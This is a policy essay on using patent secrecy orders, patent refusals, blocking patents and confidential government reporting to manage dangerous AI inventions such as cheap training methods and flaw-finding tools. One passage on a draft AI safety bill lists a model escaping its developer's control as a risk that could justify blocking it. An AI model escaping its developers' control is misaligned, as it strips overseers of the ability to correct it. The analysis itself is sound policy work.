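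A secrecy order stops people from publishing their own ideas, a restriction American lawyers call a prior restraint. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them. Nestor argues that a private inventor should have an even stronger case than the newspapers, since the inventor's secrets never belonged to the government.

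One possible answer from the government is that nobody has to apply for a patent, so the inventor accepted the risk. This is not very convincing, because the inventor cannot publish in any form once the order arrives, and many applicants don't know that their work is sensitive.

A better answer is that some technical information is dangerous enough to justify a restraint. Courts have long accepted that the government may stop people from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1979 a federal judge went further and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Nestor accepts that some threats would meet the standard and that the Act as a whole may be constitutional, but she argues that particular orders may not be.

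In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how the same rules would apply if the government classified AI research. They conclude that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government would have more freedom to restrict weights than a patent application, which is mostly explanation.

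Under this test, an order on a tested recipe for a new nerve agent would have a good chance of surviving. An order on the cheaper training method would be much harder to defend, because the harm depends on what other people later train and how they use it. The government could correctly argue that publication is irreversible, but that alone does not make the threat direct or immediate. Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. The comparison is stronger for inventions with a specific destructive use than for general methods.

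### Due process

The procedure is open to criticism even if the restraint is lawful. The government decides without a hearing, the inventor may not learn the reason, and the sponsoring agency decides whether to lift its own order. The Act lets inventors sue for money but gives them no way to ask a court to end the secrecy. If a case reaches court, the government can withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege.

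A 1980 congressional report said the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real", and Nestor thinks this is still true. Courts have also ruled that compensation under the Act is an inventor's only remedy for financial losses, so inventors cannot sue the government for taking their property. Nestor proposes better court procedures for inventions that are still secret. She would also preserve inventors' right to bring a free-speech claim after the government lifts an order, when a court might otherwise say there is nothing left to decide.

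A small independent panel with security clearances and technical expertise could hear objections in private, so the sponsoring agency would not have to judge them. This would address the reasonable concern, raised by defenders of the present system, that a public hearing would reveal the secret. With about five petitions a year, the panel would not need full-time staff.

### Proposals to widen secrecy

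In April 2012 the USPTO asked the public whether it should also withhold applications whose publication would harm the nation's economic security. The idea had a precedent in East Germany, which created secret patents for economic reasons in 1968. The United States did not adopt it.

Põld's *Preserving Secrecy within the Patent System to Safeguard Western Countries' Technological Innovation* revives the idea in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 Russia let its companies use inventions belonging to patent owners from "unfriendly countries" without permission or payment. Põld argues that countries that refuse to respect Western patents should not be able to learn from the patent documents. She proposes withholding the technical descriptions of dual-use inventions, identified using the European Union's export-control list, and compensating inventors who could not commercialise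 their work.

She also points out that private companies now develop many of the inventions that matter for security. Governments directly funded nearly 70% of business research in the largest developed economies before 1970, but only about 10% in 2018. This shift is a good reason to look beyond defence contractors, but a weaker reason to make whole categories of private inventions secret, since their owners have customers to serve.

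The greatest problem is scale. If dual-use secrecy applied to just 1% of the roughly 600,000 applications filed in the United States each year, the government would issue about 6,000 new orders annually, nearly as many as are now in force. General AI methods would raise that number, because almost any of them could have a military use. Economic secrecy would be broader still, and Põld herself doubts whether governments can tell which inventions are economically vital. Economic secrecy would also keep the knowledge from domestic companies, which are usually best placed to build on it.

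A narrower change would make more sense for AI. British law already covers information that could harm public safety as well as national security. American law could adopt a similar test for inventions that a defence agency might overlook because no army wants them, such as a method for making an easily produced poison. Officials should have to show that publication would give a malicious reader substantial help beyond what is already public, rather than merely label the invention dual-use.

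### Whether secrecy orders push AI developers away from patents

At current rates, the threat of an order probably influences AI developers very little. The 18 orders on private inventors in 2025 amount to about one in every 33,000 applications. Hansen had never had an order come up in more than 25 years as a patent attorney. Even if a leading AI developer faced a hundred times the average risk, it could expect one order for every 330 applications, and OpenAI and Anthropic together filed about a tenth that many in 2025. Developers have much stronger reasons to prefer trade secrets, such as the difficulty of detecting infringement.

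The threat could matter more for an individual invention that its owner knows is sensitive. A company that keeps such an invention as a trade secret can still tell new employees, show it to investors and license it. Under a Type III order it might lose all three options, with only a speculative claim for compensation. A well-advised company would consider this before filing, so the system may discourage the applications that officials most want to see.

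Widening the system would make this worse. Some companies that had experienced secrecy orders on a large scale moved away from affected fields after the war. A government that issued thousands of orders on AI inventions should expect a similar reaction, and officials would then depend more on confidential reporting outside the patent system.

Drug-discovery companies are the most likely to keep filing, because they need patents to recover the cost of developing a medicine. They also have the most to lose from a long secrecy order, since a patent's twenty years run from filing and a medicine can take more than ten to reach the market. A government that wants these companies to keep describing their inventions to officials should keep its orders short, let medical research continue while an order is in force, and compensate the companies promptly for any delay.

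## Refusing a patent, or holding one to block use

A secrecy order postpones a patent without rejecting it. A government can also refuse outright to patent an invention it considers harmful, while a private owner can try to use a patent to stop anyone from using the invention. People who favor either approach often confuse permission to patent an invention, permission to use it and permission to publish it.

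### Three separate permissions

Suppose a company invents software that identifies strangers in the street from their faces. The patent office decides whether the company may stop competitors from using the invention, and a privacy regulator decides whether anyone may operate the software. Publishing a description of the invention normally requires no permission from either.

If the patent office refuses the patent, the company can still sell the software. Its competitors can sell it too, because nobody has a right to stop them. If the application is already public, anyone may follow its description for free.

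An invention can also be patentable where its use is illegal. One reason, according to the European Patent Office's *Matter contrary to "ordre public" or morality*, is that a company might manufacture a product in Europe for export to countries that allow its use.

Refusing a patent removes the profits that come with exclusivity, which could discourage investment in a harmful invention that takes years to develop, but this argument is much weaker for software that a small team can write in a few months. Refusal may even increase the supply of a harmful product, since a company with a monopoly usually charges more and sells less than several competitors would. That restriction on supply is normally a drawback of patents, but it is useful when the product is harmful.

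### Grounds for refusal

The TRIPS agreement limits when most countries can refuse a patent. According to IPPT's *Article 27*, members must make patents available "in all fields of technology", so a country cannot simply exclude AI. Under Article 27(2), members may refuse a patent if they need to prevent commercial exploitation of the invention to protect public order or morality, including human life. A country that allows companies to sell a product would therefore struggle to justify refusing a patent on it. The article covers the exploitation of inventions rather than access to information about them, and each country decides how to handle refused applications.

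Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention has a similar exclusion. The European Patent Office's *Exceptions to patentability*, part of its guidelines for examiners, limits it to "rare and extreme cases". An examiner asks whether the public would probably find the invention so abhorrent that a patent would be inconceivable, as with antipersonnel mines. An invention that could be abused is not excluded for that reason if it also has an acceptable use. Dual-use inventions have an acceptable use by definition, so a drug-discovery model, a cheaper training method and a flaw-finding tool would all pass this test.

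European refusals also come too late to keep an application's text secret, because the European Patent Office almost always publishes an application before examiners assess the invention. The European Patent Convention originally excluded inventions whose "publication or exploitation" would offend public order or morality. In the office's *Revision of the EPC* (1999), its president proposed deleting "publication" for this reason, and the member states later did so.

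The president admitted that the office could omit passages but could not withhold a whole application. The staff who checked applications before publication either lacked technical training or were short of time. The president still advised against a special screening body, partly because applicants could use the international route, where WIPO would publish the text anyway. The office had also never had to refuse an application on this ground in its first 20 years. This is weak reassurance about dangerous text, because staff who lacked training or time might not have noticed any.

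European law is more specific in biotechnology. An EU directive, reproduced in *Patentability*, bars patents on several things, including processes for cloning human beings. A legislature could write a similar list for AI that included, say, software for designing nerve agents, but applicants would probably respond by claiming software for designing molecules in general.

China's Article 5 is broader. It excludes inventions that violate the law or social morality or harm the public interest, and since January 2026 examiners have had specific instructions for applying it to AI. CGTN (2025) reported that a patent official presented the change as stricter ethical examination. AFD China's *Key Points Of The Latest Amendments To Guidelines For Patent Examination* (2025) adds that examiners may examine the description as well as the claims when necessary, so leaving the objectionable part out of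 the claims may not prevent a refusal.

The translation by China IP Law Update includes two teaching examples of refused applications. In one, a shop's cameras identify customers by their faces and work out which mattresses they like, without their knowledge and in breach of privacy law. In the other, a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash chooses whom to hit, using a model trained on pedestrians' age and sex. There seems to be no publicly known case, in China or anywhere else, of a real AI patent application being refused on public-order grounds.

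The Chinese examples involve harm from using the invention as intended, and neither description would help an attacker much. But China's procedure has one advantage over Europe's. The Chinese office publishes an application only after a preliminary examination, which includes a check for obvious violations of Article 5, so it can refuse a blatant case before anyone outside the office reads it.

The United States has no general public-order exclusion, but it has a narrow one for atomic weapons. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, published on govinfo, bars patents on inventions "useful solely" in such weapons. Congress also revoked existing patents of this kind and promised their owners compensation.

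*In re Brueckner* (Miller, 1980) shows how much the word "solely" matters. The patent office had refused claims to a pellet of fusion fuel for use with lasers because such pellets were mainly used to develop weapons. The appeal court reversed the refusal because the pellet also had non-weapon uses. The Department of Energy, which was responsible for nuclear weapons, had supported the inventor's reading of the law.

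Under the rules in force in 1980, the patent office would have kept the pellet's design unpublished in its files if it had refused the patent. Today it would normally publish such an application whether or not it granted the patent, unless a secrecy order or nuclear classification rules prevented it.

| Rule | What it excludes | Effect on dual-use AI | What happens to a refused application |
|---|---|---|---|
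| TRIPS Article 27(2) | Inventions whose exploitation a country needs to prevent | Each country decides, within limits | Each country decides |
| European Article 53(a) | Inventions the public would find abhorrent | Patentable if it has an acceptable use | Almost always public already |
| Chinese Article 5 | Inventions that are illegal, immoral or against the public interest | Depends on the use described | Unpublished if refused at the preliminary check, otherwise usually public |
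| American atomic-weapons bar | Inventions useful solely in atomic weapons | None, apart from nuclear weapons | Normally public at 18 months, unless secrecy rules apply |

A separate provision of American law lets an inventor patent an invention with both peaceful and weapons uses, but the patent gives no rights over its use in atomic weapons. This keeps private patents from obstructing the government's weapons programme. The provision would be a poor model for preventing misuse of AI, because it takes away the owner's power to object to the most dangerous use.

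### Owning a patent to prevent harm

A patent owner can sue without making or selling anything. Mullin (2026), in *The Justice Department Wants To Give Patent Trolls More Power*, complains that most tech patent lawsuits come from companies that make no real products and acquire patents to extract payments. Someone with better motives could acquire a patent on a dangerous invention and refuse to license it.

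However, winning a lawsuit might not stop the use. Since the Supreme Court decided *eBay v. MercExchange* in 2006, American courts do not automatically order an infringer to stop, and a patent owner with no product often gets only money. The federal government can also use any American patent without permission if it pays compensation.

A less drastic approach is to license the invention with ethical conditions. The Broad Institute, a research centre with important patents on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, attached such conditions when it licensed the technique to the seed company Monsanto in 2016. The licence ruled out gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. It also ruled out sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy every year, and work on tobacco products for human use.

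Such conditions were well suited to Monsanto, which wanted a licence, had a lot to lose in court, and sold seeds that outsiders could test. But they don't bind people who never ask for a licence. Patents did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Crouch, a law professor, argues in *Using Intellectual Property to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that intellectual property helps to steer innovation but is poorly suited to regulating AI directly, because it lacks the means to deal with problems such as biased algorithms, invasions of privacy and concentrated power. Trade secrecy can also keep regulators from seeing how a system works. This seems right about AI regulation as a whole, but it leaves open whether a patent could block one particular product.

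The forum post *Patent Trolling to Save the World* proposes a more ambitious version, though its author disclaims any expertise in patent law. Altruistic experts would invent dangerous or harmful techniques before anyone else, patent them, and sue to keep others from using them. Charities could also buy such patents from inventors. The post's best example is the battery cage for hens. If an animal lover had patented it and refused to license it, farms might have had to do without it for twenty years.

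One commenter compared the plan to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study the threat. The author replied that profitable inventions will probably appear anyway, so the altruist adds little danger by inventing them first. That defence works only if someone else would have made the invention soon. If rediscovery would have taken more than twenty years, the altruist has brought the harm forward.

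Another commenter suggested patenting many speculative ideas without doing the research, since American law does not require a working version. This would avoid creating new capabilities. But a patent that does not explain how to make the invention is vulnerable in court, and one that does gives readers the help the plan was meant to withhold.

### A blocking patent on a training method

Suppose a charity invents the cheaper training method and applies for an American patent in January 2027. The patent office publishes the application in July 2028 and grants the patent in 2030. For about two years, any AI developer can read the method, but the charity has no patent to enforce. At best, it can later claim a royalty for some of that period.

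Once the patent is granted, the charity has the usual difficulty detecting infringement, because training happens inside private data centres. Engineers who have read the patent may also be able to avoid its claims by changing a step.

Even a developer that expects to lose in court might reasonably risk infringing the patent. Suppose the method cuts the cost of a training run from $1 billion to $100 million, the charity has a 10% chance of detecting the infringement, and it then has a 50% chance of winning. The developer faces a 5% chance of paying damages to save $900 million, so damages would have to exceed $18 billion for infringement to lose money on average. American courts usually base damages on a reasonable royalty and can triple them for wilful infringement. If the royalty equalled the whole saving and the court tripled it, the developer would owe $2.7 billion, which at a 5% chance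 averages $135 million.

These numbers are invented, and an order to stop using the method could cost a developer more than damages would. But detection would have to be much more likely before the threat of a lawsuit changed many decisions.

A developer could also train its model in a country where the charity has no patent. American law restricts imports of products made abroad by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) an appeal court held that this restriction covers only physical goods, not information. A company that trained a model abroad and sold Americans only the model's answers would probably fall outside the restriction. In the United States, a company that had secretly used the method commercially for at least a year before the charity filed could usually keep using it. Criminals would ignore the patent, and anyone could use the method once the patent expired in 2047.

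The forum post's author dropped the plan for AI after a commenter warned that a campaign of lawsuits might push developers to defend themselves by patenting methods they now keep secret. Defensive patents are little use against a charity that sells nothing, which weakens this argument. But developers might instead publish their methods to prevent the charity from patenting them, which would be just as bad for secrecy.

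### Where a blocking patent can work

The strategy is more promising against a product that people can see, sold by a company that can be sued, like the face-recognition software. If the patent covers something visible in the app, such as pointing a phone at a stranger and getting a name, the patent owner can buy a copy and compare it with the claims. The seller has assets and customers in the country, and app stores may remove the product to avoid being sued.

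What people can learn from the patent must also add little danger. This is likely true of the app, since face recognition is already well known, but not of a new way to make a toxin.

A patent on a tool that finds software flaws would be an intermediate case. The owner could license it only to security companies that vet their customers and report serious flaws to software maintainers. Those conditions might improve the behaviour of legitimate companies, but intruders could still build the tool from the description in the patent.

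The owner also needs money, and a commenter on the forum post thought influencing AI developers would take hundreds of millions of dollars. If the owner goes bankrupt, its creditors may sell the patent to someone who wants to license it as widely as possible. A charity that holds a blocking patent should therefore restrict the patent's sale from the start and expect a determined creditor to challenge the restriction.

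### Denying patents to listed companies

A bill introduced by US Congressman Scott Fitzgerald in June 2026 would bar patents based on who owns them rather than what they cover. His office presents it as a way to counter China's influence on the American patent system (Office of Congressman Scott Fitzgerald, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026* (2026) would bar certain companies from receiving new American patents, enforcing existing ones or using fast-track examination. It covers companies on Treasury and Pentagon lists of Chinese military-linked firms, makers of communications equipment that the Federal Communications Commission considers a security risk, and all of their affiliates. The president could waive these restrictions for up to 180 days at a time.

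Listed companies could still file applications and own patents. The bill also does not restrict who may read published patents, so it would not address Senator Jim Banks's complaint that Chinese companies use AI to mine American patent applications. Banks urged stronger protection against this in July, IANS reported in *US Senator* (2026).

The bill might even reduce what Americans learn from Chinese companies, since a company that cannot get an American patent has little reason to file in the United States. But American manufacturers could use the listed companies' existing inventions without fear of a lawsuit, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026 (H.R. 9142)* (2026). The firm also warns that China would probably retaliate against American patent owners.

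The bill was before the House Judiciary Committee in July. In October, MLex's *Congress floats crackdown on US patents for some Chinese companies* still described legislation of this kind as a proposal. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

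## Reporting unpatented inventions to government in confidence

A patent office can screen, delay or refuse an invention only after someone applies for a patent on it. If the company with the cheaper training method keeps it as a trade secret, no examiner reads a description of it or refers it to the defence agencies. The company can train models with the method for years, and officials may first hear of it when it leaks or when a competitor publishes something similar.

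To learn about such inventions earlier, a government needs a separate reporting duty, or at least a channel that developers choose to use. Whoever drafts it has to settle seven points. For the training method, reasonable answers might be:

- Who reports: the company, with a right for employees to report if it does not.
- Trigger: an experiment in which the method cuts the cost of reaching a given level of ability to a third or less.
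- Deadline: two weeks after the experiment, and before any paper or release.
- Contents: what the method achieves, how good the evidence is and who knows about it, but not full instructions.
- Recipient: one named office whose staff can understand the report.
- Permitted uses: judging the danger and warning people who can defend against it, but not helping competitors or negotiating government contracts.
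- Consequence: what officials may do after a report, and what happens to a company that fails to make one.

The trigger for reporting is the hardest of these to write, because researchers usually arrive at a method gradually and no particular day counts as the day of the invention. A dated event, such as an experiment or a decision to use the method in a large training run, gives both sides something they can check later.

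### Szilard's secret patent

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, worked out in London how a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy. He applied for British patents the next year, but wanted to keep the chain reaction from the public because it might lead to a bomb. Under British law at the time, an inventor could assign a patent to the War Office or the Admiralty, which could then keep it secret.

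The War Office declined Szilard's patent in October 1935 because it saw no reason for secrecy for its own work. With help from the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, Szilard then approached the Admiralty, which accepted the patent in 1936. The text stayed secret until 1949.

Szilard used the patent system only to report an invention that no official had asked about. The War Office's mistake is understandable, since nobody yet knew of an element that would sustain a chain reaction. Scientists in Berlin did not discover uranium fission until December 1938. An inventor may recognise a danger years before officials can confirm it, so a reporting office should keep reports that seem unimportant and reread them when the science changes. It also helps if the inventor can try a second office.

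The secrecy had little effect on other physicists. In early 1939 Szilard asked colleagues abroad not to publish results on the neutrons that fission releases. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and within days of its April paper, physicists in Germany alerted their government to the possibilities of nuclear energy.

### Reports on atomic inventions

Congress later made reporting compulsory in this field. Section 151(c) of the Atomic Energy Act requires inventors to send what is now the Department of Energy a complete description of any invention useful for producing or using atomic energy or special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. They must do so within 180 days of first discovering, or first having reason to believe, that the invention has such a use.

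An inventor can file a patent application within that time instead of the report, but the patent office must tell the department about such applications and let it read them. The government can therefore review the invention whether the inventor patents it or keeps it secret, which is the feature most worth copying for AI.

The department must keep reports confidential, except to carry out other federal laws or in special circumstances. Inventors who have reported and have no other right to payment can apply for an award. Section 151(c) has no penalty of its own, but wilful violations fall under a general criminal provision in the Act.

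Some of this would work badly for AI. At METR's November 2026 estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models can complete would roughly triple in 180 days. The word "useful" would cover almost every AI invention, and a complete description of an invention would help anyone who stole it. There seems to be no public count of section 151(c) reports, so nobody outside government can tell how well inventors comply. Officials also have other ways to notice nuclear research because it needs materials that the government controls, whereas AI research mostly needs computers, which companies can buy or rent.

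### Reports from federally funded researchers

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own the inventions they make with federal research money, provided they report them. When a researcher tells the university's patent staff about an invention in writing, the university has two months to tell the agency that funded the work. Its report must identify the grant and the inventors, and explain the invention's nature, purpose and operation in enough detail to be clearly understood. It must also mention any sale, public use or publication of the invention, and any manuscript submitted to a journal, even if it has not yet been accepted.

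The university then normally has up to two years to decide whether to keep ownership, and another year to apply for a patent. Agencies may withhold the report from the public for a reasonable time so that publication does not jeopardize the application.

If a recipient of federal funding fails to report an invention properly, the government can take ownership of it. Campbell Plastics, a small company that developed a protective mask for the Army, mentioned parts of its work in progress reports but never submitted the required invention form. The Army claimed the patent, and a federal appeal court upheld its decision in 2004. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found in 1999 that recipients were not complying with the reporting rules despite this risk.

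Bayh-Dole reports are meant to protect the government's property rights, so the form has no question about misuse. An agency could easily add one. The Act covers only federally funded inventions that may be patentable, which might exclude an abstract training method, and the largest AI developers rely mainly on private money. A university group working on drug-discovery models is more likely to submit useful reports.

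### Early access to American models

The US government learns about unpatented AI mainly by testing models. Its main civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public reports on the tests. The accounting firm EY reports that the government announced new voluntary agreements between CAISI and several leading developers on 5 May 2026.

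President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 four weeks later. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Agencies build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as covered frontier models.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
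3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

Agencies have to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of access, but the administration dropped it after industry complaints, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

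The order works best for something like the flaw-finding tool, if the tool is itself a powerful model. It would probably miss the drug-discovery model, because the tests measure only cyber abilities. It would also miss the training method, because officials who test a finished model learn what it can do, but not necessarily that it cost a tenth of the usual amount to train, or why.

A separate part of the order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

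### A framework that nobody outside can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for access. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Companies discussed it with the White House the next day. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists basic unanswered questions, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers can also share them with foreign governments.

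The framework reportedly excludes open models. This would be a serious gap, because early warning matters most for a release that nobody can reverse. An American framework could hardly reach Chinese developers, but it could cover American developers of open models. The exclusion may have a practical reason, since "trusted partners" make little sense for a model that anyone can soon download. That is a reason to write a different procedure for open models, with testing before the weights are released.

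On 29 September Trump signed another order, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord he signed the same day with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI was more important for safety. Its main commitments are that each company will set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

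The accord adds little to what government knows, because the audit reports go to each company's own board. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee the enterprise. Some companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Such a body could receive confidential reports on new methods, but it would first have to be given that job and hire staff who could understand the reports.

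### Whether the arrangement is really voluntary

Critics think the government is already licensing frontier models without admitting it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) bases this mainly on two events in June. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the first order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from using the models. It could not do so reliably, so it withdrew both.

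On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, which went ahead the next day.

Reddy argues that the incentives make participation nearly compulsory. Because the tests are classified, a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model qualifies. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which is commercially valuable.

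The administration can point to section 3(c) and to the order's stated policy of working with industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance has praised cooperation with AI companies as preferable to regulating them. Trump argues that companies understand they have to police themselves and that restrictions would slow a technology in which America leads. Defenders could add that the GPT-5.6 delay was short, and that voluntary testing could start within weeks while Congress was still arguing over bills.

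The GPT-5.6 release is good evidence that a government request strongly influences developers. It does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, and the export controls on Anthropic came from the Commerce Department rather than through the framework. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor withdraw two models, so it could not have considered the request entirely optional. The arrangement is worse for developers than an ordinary licence in one respect, because a licensing law would normally include published criteria and a right of appeal.

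The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with disclosure and court review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the existing tests but bringing in federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because the NSA now both sets and applies the standard. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

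The dispute matters for a reporting duty because a company that expects a report to delay its product has a reason to report late or to avoid running the test that would trigger the report.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

A group of policy researchers made an older, more ambitious proposal in June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts. They suggested a system of coordinated disclosure for dual-use AI capabilities, an idea borrowed from computer security. In that field, someone who discovers a software flaw often tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing.

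Their system has three roles. Finders discover dangerous abilities. They may be developers, outside evaluators, independent researchers or government testers. A coordinator, preferably a government office, receives their reports and decides which are serious. It passes the serious ones to defenders, such as the agency responsible for that kind of danger, other AI companies, or laboratories that make DNA to order.

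In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which informs the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens security around the model. Officials and the developer then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

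Confidential reporting depends on attackers either not knowing about the reported ability or not having access to a model that has it. Even then, a report helps only if someone can act on it. Software maintainers can fix a flaw, and DNA manufacturers can improve their screening of orders. If the invention is a much cheaper training method, there is no obvious group that could defend against it. Officials could still tighten security at the company, revise any thresholds based on computing power and prepare for other developers to catch up, but they could not fix the underlying problem.

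The proposal also gave reasons why finders stay silent. Companies fear leaks and damage to their reputation. Testers may break the law by confirming that a model can reveal nuclear secrets, and employees may have signed nondisclosure agreements. There was also no obvious office to contact. The researchers wanted Congress to create the coordinator, fund government testing and protect people who report. They wanted other bodies to develop a common reporting form.

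No government has adopted the whole plan. It was designed to build on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report certain test results to the Commerce Department. Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025. Some pieces have since returned in other forms, including pre-release testing and the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's partial return of Mythos to a small group of approved cyber defenders, which Reddy describes, looks somewhat like the imaginary case. But that arrangement came from negotiation over one model, and there is still no standing procedure for the next finder.

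### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would put parts of this into law. Safety advocates treat the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as the standard. An earlier bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Audits alone would be a poor substitute for event-based reports, because a company that discovered a dangerous method just after one audit might not discuss it with anyone for nearly six months.

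The Senate has made less progress. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by late September. A Republican objection then blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in confidence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's reporting terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the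 department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

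The 72-hour deadline runs from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait seven more weeks before reporting it. Requiring an imminent risk also undermines early warning, which is meant to give defenders time before the danger is imminent.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply and finds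 it inadequate, since congressional offices would reasonably read a draft bill as the company's request. Anthropic has promised revisions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The table compares Anthropic's draft with the schemes already in force.

| Design point | Atomic Energy Act | Bayh-Dole Act | Order 14409 | Anthropic draft |
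|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Inventor | Recipient of federal research money | Developer, if willing | Registered evaluator |
| Trigger | Reason to think the invention useful in atomic energy | Patent staff receive the inventor's written disclosure | Model may pass a secret cyber threshold | Assessment finds an imminent listed risk |
| Timing | Within 180 days | Within two months | Up to 30 days' access before partners get the model | Within 72 hours of the assessment's end |
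| Contents | Complete description | Enough for a clear understanding | Access to the model | Evaluator's finding |
| Recipient | Department of Energy | Funding agency | NSA and other agencies | Commerce Department |
| Permitted uses | Mainly carrying out federal law | Mainly managing rights in the invention | Testing, within agreed limits | Deciding whether to act against the model |
| Consequence | Possible award, or prosecution for wilful silence | Loss of ownership for failing to report | None in the order itself | Possible block on the model |

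A privately funded company that kept the training method secret would have nothing to report under any of these four schemes. Some states and the European Union have their own reporting duties, but these also focus more on models and incidents than on methods.

### Giving developers a reason to report

Szilard reported out of conscience, but a government cannot rely on every company to do the same. A company that cares only about money will report an invention if

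C < B + qF

where C is the expected cost of reporting, B is any benefit from doing so, q is the chance that officials discover an unreported invention, and F is the penalty for hiding it.

Suppose the training method is worth $500 million to the company as a secret, and the company sees a 1% chance that a report will leak and destroy that value. It also expects the report to delay a product by 13 days, as with GPT-5.6, at a cost of $1 million a day. Reporting then costs $18 million on average. If reporting brings the company no benefit and officials would discover only one hidden invention in ten, the penalty for not reporting has to exceed $180 million to make reporting the less expensive choice.

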